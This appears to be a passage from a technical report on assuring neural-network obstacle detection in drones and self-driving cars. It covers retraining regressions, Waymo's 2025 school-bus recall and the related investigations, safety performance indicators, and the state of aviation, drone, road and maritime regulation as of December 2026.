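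The guard cannot help with a cable that the range sensor cannot detect. If 5% of encounters involve such cables, the drone meets one every 200 hours, and its network can miss at most 1 in 5,000 of them to stay within 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, even if nothing else causes a collision. Showing that the network meets this limit would take about 15,000 cable encounters without a miss. Mapping the cables, or flying slowly enough for the sensors to detect them in time, is likely to be cheaper.

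## Does the safety case survive retraining and a changing world?

A safety case supports claims about one version of a network in one stated environment. If the delivery drone's developer retrains the network to detect more cables, the result is a new network, and the 3,000 test encounters behind the 1 in 1,000 figure tested only the old one. The evidence can also go out of date without retraining, as builders put up cranes, trees lose their leaves and the service moves into new districts.

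### How fixing one failure causes another

Retraining rarely changes one behaviour alone, because the same weights serve every kind of obstacle. Take a detector with only two weights. It gives each object the score

w₁ × straightness + w₂ × contrast

and reports an obstacle if the score is above 1. With weights of 0.5 and 1, a cable with straightness 1 and contrast 0.3 scores 0.8, so the detector misses it. A vapour trail with straightness 1 and contrast 0.2 scores 0.7, and the detector rightly ignores it. A training step that raises the cable's score adds a multiple of the cable's own features to the weights. With a multiple of 0.3, the weights become 0.8 and 1.09, and the cable scores 1.13. But the vapour trail now scores 1.02, so the detector raises a false alarm that the old version did not.

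Engineers call a new failure of this kind a regression, and Levy Birkental and colleagues measured one in their fog experiment. Training on foggy images raised the detector's average precision by 0.32 at the fifth fog density but lowered it by 0.05 in clear air. If a vehicle met only those two conditions, retraining would lower its average score unless it spent at least 14% of its operation in the fog. The retrained detector would be worse for the example drone, which is not allowed to fly in fog.

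A retrained network can also fail in encounters that the old version handled, even if the overall failure rate is unchanged. Suppose the old version fails in 3 of 3,000 test encounters, and the new version fails in 3 different ones. The team should run both versions on the same encounters and examine every one that only the new version fails. If all three new failures involve missed cranes, for example, the network could have a serious fault.

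### Which evidence carries over

| Evidence | After retraining | After a change in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep, if the network's role is the same | Review |
| Tests on recorded images | Rerun, with some new images | Add images of the new conditions |
| Test flights | Repeat | Repeat in the new conditions |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat | Keep, if their assumptions still hold |
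| Tests of the brakes and the switch | Keep | Keep, unless wind or load differs |
| Share of network failures that the fallback catches | Estimate again | Estimate again |
| Alarm thresholds of the run-time monitor | Check, and reset if necessary | Check, and reset if necessary |
| Past operating hours | Supporting evidence only | Supporting evidence only |

Retraining the network can change the share of its failures that the fallback catches, which is easy to overlook because the fallback itself stays the same. Suppose the old network fails in 100 of 100,000 encounters, 99 with trees and one with a cable, and the fallback catches all the tree failures but misses the cable. Retraining then eliminates the tree failures. The network now fails only once in 100,000 encounters, but the fallback misses that failure, so the drone has as many collisions as before. Using the old 99% catch rate in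 the safety case would wrongly imply a hundredfold reduction in collisions.

Past hours can still shorten the new tests if the team uses them to support the prior confidence used in the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. The team could base that confidence partly on its record of earlier updates. If one update in five had missed the target failure rate, the team could hardly claim more than 80% confidence that the new one meets it, and would still need 1,730 clean encounters.

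### Waymo's school-bus recall

In 2025 a software update caused Waymo's driverless taxis to drive past stopped school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that the cars had passed 100 million miles of driving in July, and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

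The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found violations that its bus drivers had not reported.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release of 20 August, which the company deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Those predictions fed an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Testing the predictions or the feature alone could have missed this fault, because it came from the interaction between them. Waymo doesn't say whether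 the change involved a retrained network, but retraining a prediction network could have the same effect.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions.

The violations continued after Waymo said on 5 November that it had updated the software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's statement. In one of those five, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars may not yet have had the update, but that cannot explain the later violations. On 1 December, a car passed a bus that had stood with its red lights flashing for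 nearly a minute, according to an official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more between 11 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

The letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. The next five violations occurred over about five school weeks, excluding holidays, or about one a week. If the true rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, the chance of five or fewer in that time would still have been about 24%. These counts are too small to show whether the update helped.

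In early December, the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations after the test.

### What federal investigators have found

The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. Its most detailed published findings concern a different kind of failure, on 12 January. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, ahead of all other traffic. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers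 also passed the bus.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It later added a 25 March incident to the investigation (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The period after the update is much longer than the period before it, so this alone does not prove that the update failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In the Austin district's count up to mid-January, 14 of the 24 violations came before the update, so the later incidents that NHTSA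 counted probably include some that the district had not listed.

Waymo said it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). At one violation a week, about 20 weeks of school without a citation would be almost impossible by chance. If Waymo's statement is complete, something it changed after the recall probably worked much better than the recall remedy.

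### Which claims the events contradict

The table gives the claim that each event would contradict in a safety case for such a car.

| Event | Claim |
|---|---|
| The August release introduces a fault | Each release is at least as safe around school buses as the one before |
| The Atlanta car drives round a bus | The car stays still unless it can establish that passing is legal |
| Austin finds violations on its own video | The company's monitoring finds violations before outsiders do |
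| Violations continue after 17 November | The update removes the hazard |
| Violations follow the car-park test | The test conditions resemble real streets |
| The remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Remote staff resolve the car's doubts correctly |

The recall report identifies a fault in the prediction and planning software, but that fault accounts for only some of the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's first 19 violations were not linked to the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta have recorded nine violations since May 2025. Some of those may predate the August release.

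Waymo said the car in the September incident in Atlanta could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, which suggests that perception was at fault (*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). In the 12 January incident, the car recognised a possible school bus but relied on a person to determine the state of its signals. For most of the later incidents, the published record may not show whether perception or planning was at fault. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, with perception data where the video did not explain the car's behaviour. Those records could show which system failed.

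In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that the Waymo cars' behaviour around school buses is a problem whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo either did not know about it or did not correct it. If it was new, different software had driven the earlier safe miles, and those miles did not predict how the new release would behave around school buses. The same caution applies to fleet statistics that pool several releases.

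### Measurements that reveal a failed assumption

A safety performance indicator is a measurement, chosen in advance, that shows when an assumption in the safety case has failed. Examples are near misses per hour and the rate of unfamiliar inputs. Each indicator needs a threshold and an agreed action for when it is crossed, so that nobody has to negotiate the response after a bad result.

For school buses, an obvious indicator is the share of encounters in which the car moves off before the bus retracts its stop arm. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would give the denominator. Waymo has mentioned only "thousands" of encounters a week across the country. Dividing Austin's violations by that figure would understate the rate, because Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while many other districts rely on witnesses.

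Waymo's monitoring detected the rise in violations. But 38 days passed between the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault, on 22 September, and its decision to correct the software. Another 18 days passed before every car had the correction. Restricting service once violations reached a set threshold could have reduced the risk in the meantime.

For the delivery drone, a suitable indicator is the number of encounters per month in which the network first detects the obstacle at less than 31.5 m, the minimum detection distance that works with the drone's fallback controller. After each flight, software can locate the obstacle from close-range sensor readings, then use the log to calculate how far away the drone was when the network first detected it.

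The threshold could be seven failures in a month. The service has about 3,000 encounters a month, so the allowed rate of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters works out to three a month. A network exactly at that limit would reach seven in 3.4% of months, or about once every two and a half years. A network that fails five times as often would reach seven in two weeks on average. At the threshold, the service would immediately cut its top speed from 15 to 10 m/s until engineers find the cause. At 10 m/s, the fallback has to take over 14.5 m from the obstacle instead of 28.5 m, so many late reports would still arrive in time.

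The indicator leaves out any cable that both the network and the range sensor miss, so the operator also needs to inspect the drones for scrapes and compare the routes with fresh surveys. The rate of unfamiliar inputs can give an earlier warning that the environment has changed, for example after snow, but it can also miss a thin cable against a familiar sky.

### Learning from vehicles in service

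Supporters of continually updated safety cases want the argument to change with the evidence. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team reopens the related claim, restricts the service if necessary, and repeats the affected tests. This suits a neural network because tests before launch cannot include every crane the vehicle might encounter, and the network may change several times a year. Without updates, the safety case would soon no longer describe the vehicle accurately.

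The objection is that a company can use this process to launch early and learn about hazards by exposing the public to them. In Austin, children getting on and off buses bore that risk. The fleet also repeats its mistakes more than most people do. About 98% of the people the district cited in the first semester received only one citation, while Waymo's cars, which share software, had 24 violations by mid-January.

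How much harm learning in service causes depends on how many of the network's failures the fallback catches. In the drone example, the threshold of seven means the network fails seven times before the service slows down. If the fallback catches 99% of those failures, the expected number of collisions is 0.07. If the failures involve cables and the fallback misses 80% of them, the expected number is 5.6, and the operator will learn of the problem from a collision before the indicator reaches its threshold. Learning in service is therefore defensible only for failures that an independently tested layer of protection can catch.

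Waymo similarly argued in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability reduces the risk but does not remove it. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, away from any school bus. Blad reports Waymo's account that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit the child, who had minor injuries.

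A developer can reduce the exposure by first running the new network in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data while the old version steers. This can reveal missed obstacles without adding risk, but not problems that arise when the new network itself steers. The developer can also update a few vehicles first, though rare faults may not show up. If the August release had caused 1.5 violations a week in Austin across the full fleet, a tenth of the cars would have produced one about every seven weeks.

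The developer can also narrow the operational design domain while it investigates. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all freeway driving in the United States while it worked on a remedy for cars that entered closed lanes. California had already barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Austin's school district asked for a smaller restriction, a pause of just over eight hours a day around school journeys. Waymo refused, arguing that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were. Koopman suggests less restrictive measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route them away from school buses.

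## What do regulators and standards require?

As of December 2026, binding rules mostly require developers to provide evidence that the whole vehicle is safe. Detailed requirements for neural networks appear in guidance, drafts and voluntary standards. Those for aviation are the most developed, because aviation authorities approve software before it flies and their usual method does not work for trained networks.

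### Why tracing code to requirements fails

Aircraft software normally follows the standard DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. Developers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can trace every piece of code to a requirement, then check that their tests have run all the code. For example, the delivery drone's rule "brake when the reported distance falls to 33 m" becomes a single if-statement. Tests at 32 m and 34 m run both of its branches.

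Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage don't help with a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million weights. Every input also passes through the whole network, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, even if the weights are random.

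The old standard still applies to the program that runs the network. Following it shows that the onboard computer calculates the network's output correctly, but the network can still miss every cable.

Aviation also requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. Level A covers components whose failure could be catastrophic, followed by B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor). Any replacement for code tracing has to fit these levels.

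### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, sets out its replacement in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning. It calls the approach learning assurance. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W:

1. Write the requirements for the network and define its operational design domain.
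2. Collect, label and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the network and use the validation set to choose between versions.
4. Verify the trained network on the test set.
5. Convert the network for the onboard computer and verify it again.
6. Integrate it into the vehicle and check it against the original requirements.

The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but each has numbered objectives, which EASA adjusts to the assurance level. Developers can repeat steps, but if poor test results lead them to change the data or the training, they may need a new test set because the old one has influenced the design.

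Issue 02 is guidance and is not binding by itself, but EASA can apply the guidance's objectives to a particular project through special conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already done this for several early applicants.

### What the data must show

Objective DA-03 requires the developer to define the operating domain as a set of parameters with ranges. For a neural network that uses camera images, these parameters can include weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so a drone's domain could allow speeds up to 15 m/s at noon but only 8 m/s at dusk.

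Objective DA-04 covers the quality of the data, including their origin, resolution and labels. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two sets and should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. SMIRK's test images all came from a simulator, so they would fall short of that ideal. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate existing model, such as those reproducing collision avoidance tables. The Safety Nets described earlier are one proposed way for such networks to meet EASA's objectives.

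Under objective DM-07, the developer verifies that the data are complete and representative. One suggested check of completeness divides the domain into cells and counts the examples in each. With 5 obstacle types, 10 distance bands, 6 light conditions, 4 seasons and 8 kinds of background, the delivery drone's domain would have 9,600 cells. Ten independent examples in each would take 96,000 images, and adding one more parameter with ten values would raise that to 960,000. Backgrounds are an even greater problem because, as EASA accepts, nobody can list them all.

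Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which compresses each example to two or three numbers so that an engineer can plot the whole set and look for gaps. The plot could reveal a missing season, but probably not missing cables. A cable less than a pixel wide hardly changes an image, so pictures with and without one would appear at almost the same point.

Representative data must also match the mix of conditions in service, which can conflict with completeness. Cables are rare, so a data set with the real mix contains too few of them to cover every combination of conditions that includes a cable. A developer may need one test set with the real mix and another with additional examples of rare cases.

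### How far test results carry over

Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than on the data from its development. EASA gives a classical formula for the gap G:

G < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures the network's complexity. Setting d equal to the number of weights is a simplification that probably understates a deep network's complexity. Even so, a detector with 7.5 million weights would need about 5.5 billion training images to lower the bound to 10 percentage points, and about 130 trillion to lower it to 0.1 points.

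EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. In the meantime, it points to bounds based on a separate test set, which don't depend on the network's complexity. The formula given earlier for the taxiing network, n = ln(2/β)/(2ε²), gives about 184 test images for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, or 1.8 million for a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

That is achievable, but it requires independent images from service conditions and gives an error rate per image instead of per encounter. A developer could formally satisfy LM-04 without knowing how often the drone will fail to report a cable in time.

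### Stability and robustness

Three further objectives cover changes that should not upset the network:

- LM-11 concerns training. The developer changes some data or the random starting weights, trains again and compares the results.
- LM-12 concerns small disturbances in operation, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating domain.
- LM-13 concerns adverse conditions, including snow and fog, out-of-distribution inputs and deliberately misleading ones.

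EASA considers formal verification promising for the last of these but notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations, like the image proofs in the verification competition.

The developer proposes the acceptable limits for all these measurements, which makes sense because a network that reads runway markings needs different limits from one that finds cables. But a developer can then meet every objective by setting weak limits, unless the authority checks that the limits follow from the vehicle's safety assessment.

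Issue 02 also requires the system to record data during operation, partly for accident investigators. Such a record could have shown whether the drones in Tolleson detected the crane.

### Which networks the European proposals cover

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they rely on people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A delivery drone that avoids obstacles without human oversight would be Level 3, which Issue 02 of EASA's guidance does not cover.

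| Document | Published | Networks and uses covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | 6 March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | The same | Proposal |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Proposal, comments closed on 12 August |

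Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives the date of Issue 02 and lists obstacle detection on delivery pads among the expected drone uses. EASA (2026) gives the other two publication dates in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors.

The two main additions in Issue 03 are reinforcement learning and Level 3, which EASA (2026) describes as covering operations in which the human user is remote or not present. The end-to-end drones trained on rewards need guidance on both, but Europe will have no settled guidance on either until EASA finalises the paper.

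NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards binding rules. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 108 brings the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan lists drone manufacturers among those affected.

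Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and none at level A or B. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that it is limiting criticality at first and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. A developer can still retrain a network on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change.

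The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for aviation. Applied to drones, this would rule out unattended flight with most deep networks. The objection is reasonable where a pilot must decide whether to trust a warning, but weaker for a drone that must brake within a second, because nobody would have time to use even a perfect explanation.

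A verified fallback controller may get round the limit on levels. Conventional aircraft rules can allow a component a lower level if an independent one built to a higher level protects against its failures. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a network gets no reduction simply for being part of a larger system. The developer would have to persuade the authority that the fallback is independent, which is difficult if both systems miss thin cables.

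### The joint standard and the American approach

Europe and the United States accept the same software standard, and industry wants a shared standard for neural networks too. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on one since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard uses a W-shaped process like EASA's and covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

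The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only supervised networks that do not learn in service, up to level C. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need are due six months later.

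The FAA has started with individual projects. It approved a method for Collins Aerospace to show that a small network meets the existing rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so it is at level D. Collins had to describe the network, its operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that the draft standard focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. The FAA instead lists characteristics to measure, including expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to changes in the input. This emphasis is sensible for an obstacle detector. SMIRK's team followed a careful process, but learned only by measuring the finished system's performance that it rejected a construction worker. However, measurements depend on the choice of test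 data, so the FAA's approach still needs evidence about the development process to judge that choice.

### How SORA scales the evidence for drones

Most European drones do not go through the approval process for large aircraft. Instead, EU Regulation 2019/947 requires operators in the middle risk category to assess the risk of their operation. They usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed and EASA accepts as a way to comply.

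SORA first scores the risk to people on the ground. In version 2.5, a drone 2 m across that flies at 15 m/s over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk score of 6, based on its size, its speed and the population density. A tested parachute could reduce the score by one, and evidence that most people are inside buildings could reduce it by one more, to 4. SORA then combines this score with the risk of meeting crewed aircraft. If that air risk is low, the operation is assigned assurance level III on a scale from I to VI.

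That level sets how much evidence the operator needs for each safety measure. At level III, the target is at most one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, the same kind of approval a conventional aircraft gets.

This target asks much less of the network than the example safety case does. If every collision with an obstacle counts as a loss of control, and collisions may use the whole target, the earlier formula gives

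p ≤ 10⁻³ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1

so with a fallback that catches 99% of its failures, the network could fail in every encounter. Without a fallback it could fail in 1 in 100. SORA can accept this because the parachute and the buildings protect people after a crash. A developer who wants to meet the example's collision limit has to do far more than SORA demands.

For other aircraft, SORA is more specific. The figures below apply when the drone flies out of its pilot's sight.

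| Risk of meeting crewed aircraft | Aircraft that the drone's system should detect | Collision risk that may remain, compared with no avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 50% | Two thirds |
| Medium | About 90% | One third |
| High | As the relevant technical standards require | One tenth |

A neural network, radar or a radio receiver can provide the detection, and SORA has no separate evidence requirements for trained networks. These detection figures do not apply to cranes or cables.

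### The proposed US rule for flight beyond visual line of sight

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would replace case-by-case permission for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

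The proposal is mainly concerned with who must give way. As Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) summarises it, the drone would have priority over crewed aircraft except in four cases:

- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by radio;
- it is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports;
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
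- the encounter is over the most densely populated class of area.

In the first case, a radio receiver can detect the other aircraft without a neural network. In the other three, the drone must give way even to aircraft that broadcast nothing, so it needs cameras, radar or an outside service to detect them. A camera-based neural network like the one in *ViSafe* would be most useful in these three cases.

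Everywhere else, the pilot of an aircraft without a transmitter would have to avoid the drone. Commenters questioned how practical that is. From 1 km away, a drone 2 m wide looks less than a quarter as wide as the full moon, and an aircraft at 100 knots covers that distance in 19 seconds.

In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on its proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, to ask again about giving way and about devices that make aircraft visible by radio. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that the department wanted to avoid locking the rule into one technology and that the final version would closely resemble the published proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

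This flexibility allows for better sensors, but it also leaves technical standards and individual approvals to determine what evidence a neural network needs. The right-of-way provisions would not have helped in Tolleson either, because a crane is not an aircraft and broadcasts no signal.

### Roads: two voluntary standards and a few laws

ISO/PAS 8800, one of the two main road standards, was published in December 2024 and covers AI components in road vehicles. It extends the existing standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component, manage its data, verify it, monitor it in service and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

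UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, and requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators. A developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 to build the part of the case about the network, and UL 4600 to look for hazards outside the network that the case has missed, such as a remote assistant misjudging a school bus.

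Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and neither sets a pass mark such as 1 missed obstacle in 1,000. Whoever writes the safety case has to derive and justify that number.

Some laws do require such an argument. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Its suggested limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation, track tests and an audit of their safety management.

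A draft United Nations regulation would explicitly require a safety case. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026, and under the forum's procedures it could not take effect before 2027, even if approved. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed its own safety-case requirement in April 2025.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers, which settles part of the question that divided respondents to the Law Commission. The government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

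In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. NHTSA therefore examined Waymo's behaviour around school buses only after its cars had driven past them.

### Ships: a code that does not yet bind

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is developing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under the timetable its safety committee agreed in June 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. Countries would then gain experience with it before the IMO adopts a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032, so no mandatory code is in force as of December 2026.

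The code sets goals, such as safe navigation and a proper awareness of nearby vessels, and calls for a risk assessment showing how the ship meets them. It sets no required detection range or miss rate for a neural network. Small survey boats and underwater vehicles mostly fall outside it and depend on national rules. The international collision regulations, including the duty to keep a proper look-out, already bind ships, but they were written for human crews.

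The table brings the domains together.

| Domain | Document | Force in December 2026 | Demand on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA Issue 02 | Guidance, applied through individual projects | Evidence on data, generalisation, stability and robustness |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | Proposals | Similar evidence, with Issue 03 adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
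| Aviation, international | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Learning assurance up to level C |
| Drones, EU | Regulation 2019/947 with SORA | Regulation binding, SORA an accepted method | None specific to neural networks |
| Drones, US | Part 108 | Proposal in final review | None specific in the right-of-way provisions |
| Roads | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Requirements, data, tests and an argument for the AI component |
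| Roads | UL 4600 | Voluntary | A place in the whole vehicle's safety case |
| Roads, EU | Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for vehicles approved under it | Evidence about the whole driving system |
| Ships | IMO code for autonomous ships | No mandatory version | No numerical limit |

### Demands without an agreed method

A regulator can require evidence before there is an agreed way to produce it. EASA's research report on machine-learning approval lists several areas that need more work before practical methods exist. These are the main gaps for obstacle avoidance.

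| Demand | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Bounds on performance with unseen inputs | Formulas tight enough for large networks, or agreed rules for tests with dependent images |
| Complete and representative data | A measure that would reveal missing cables or backgrounds, since assessment still relies on expert judgement |
| Robustness throughout the operating domain | Proofs that reach beyond small changes to single images |
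| Assurance at levels A and B | Any agreed guidance |
| Assurance of reinforcement learning | A final version of Issue 03, and a later edition of ED-324 |
| Operation without a human present | Final European guidance for Level 3 |

The gap at levels A and B is most serious for large drones flying over towns, where hitting a building or another aircraft could kill people. A small supervised network at level C or D has a clearer path to approval, but the developer must still agree the details with the authority.

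For now, developers negotiate with authorities project by project, through special conditions in Europe and issue papers in the United States. This lets authorities learn from real systems before they set the rules, but a method that one authority accepts may not satisfy the other. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint FAA and EASA pilot projects and advise developers to build their networks and evidence in modules that can meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point.
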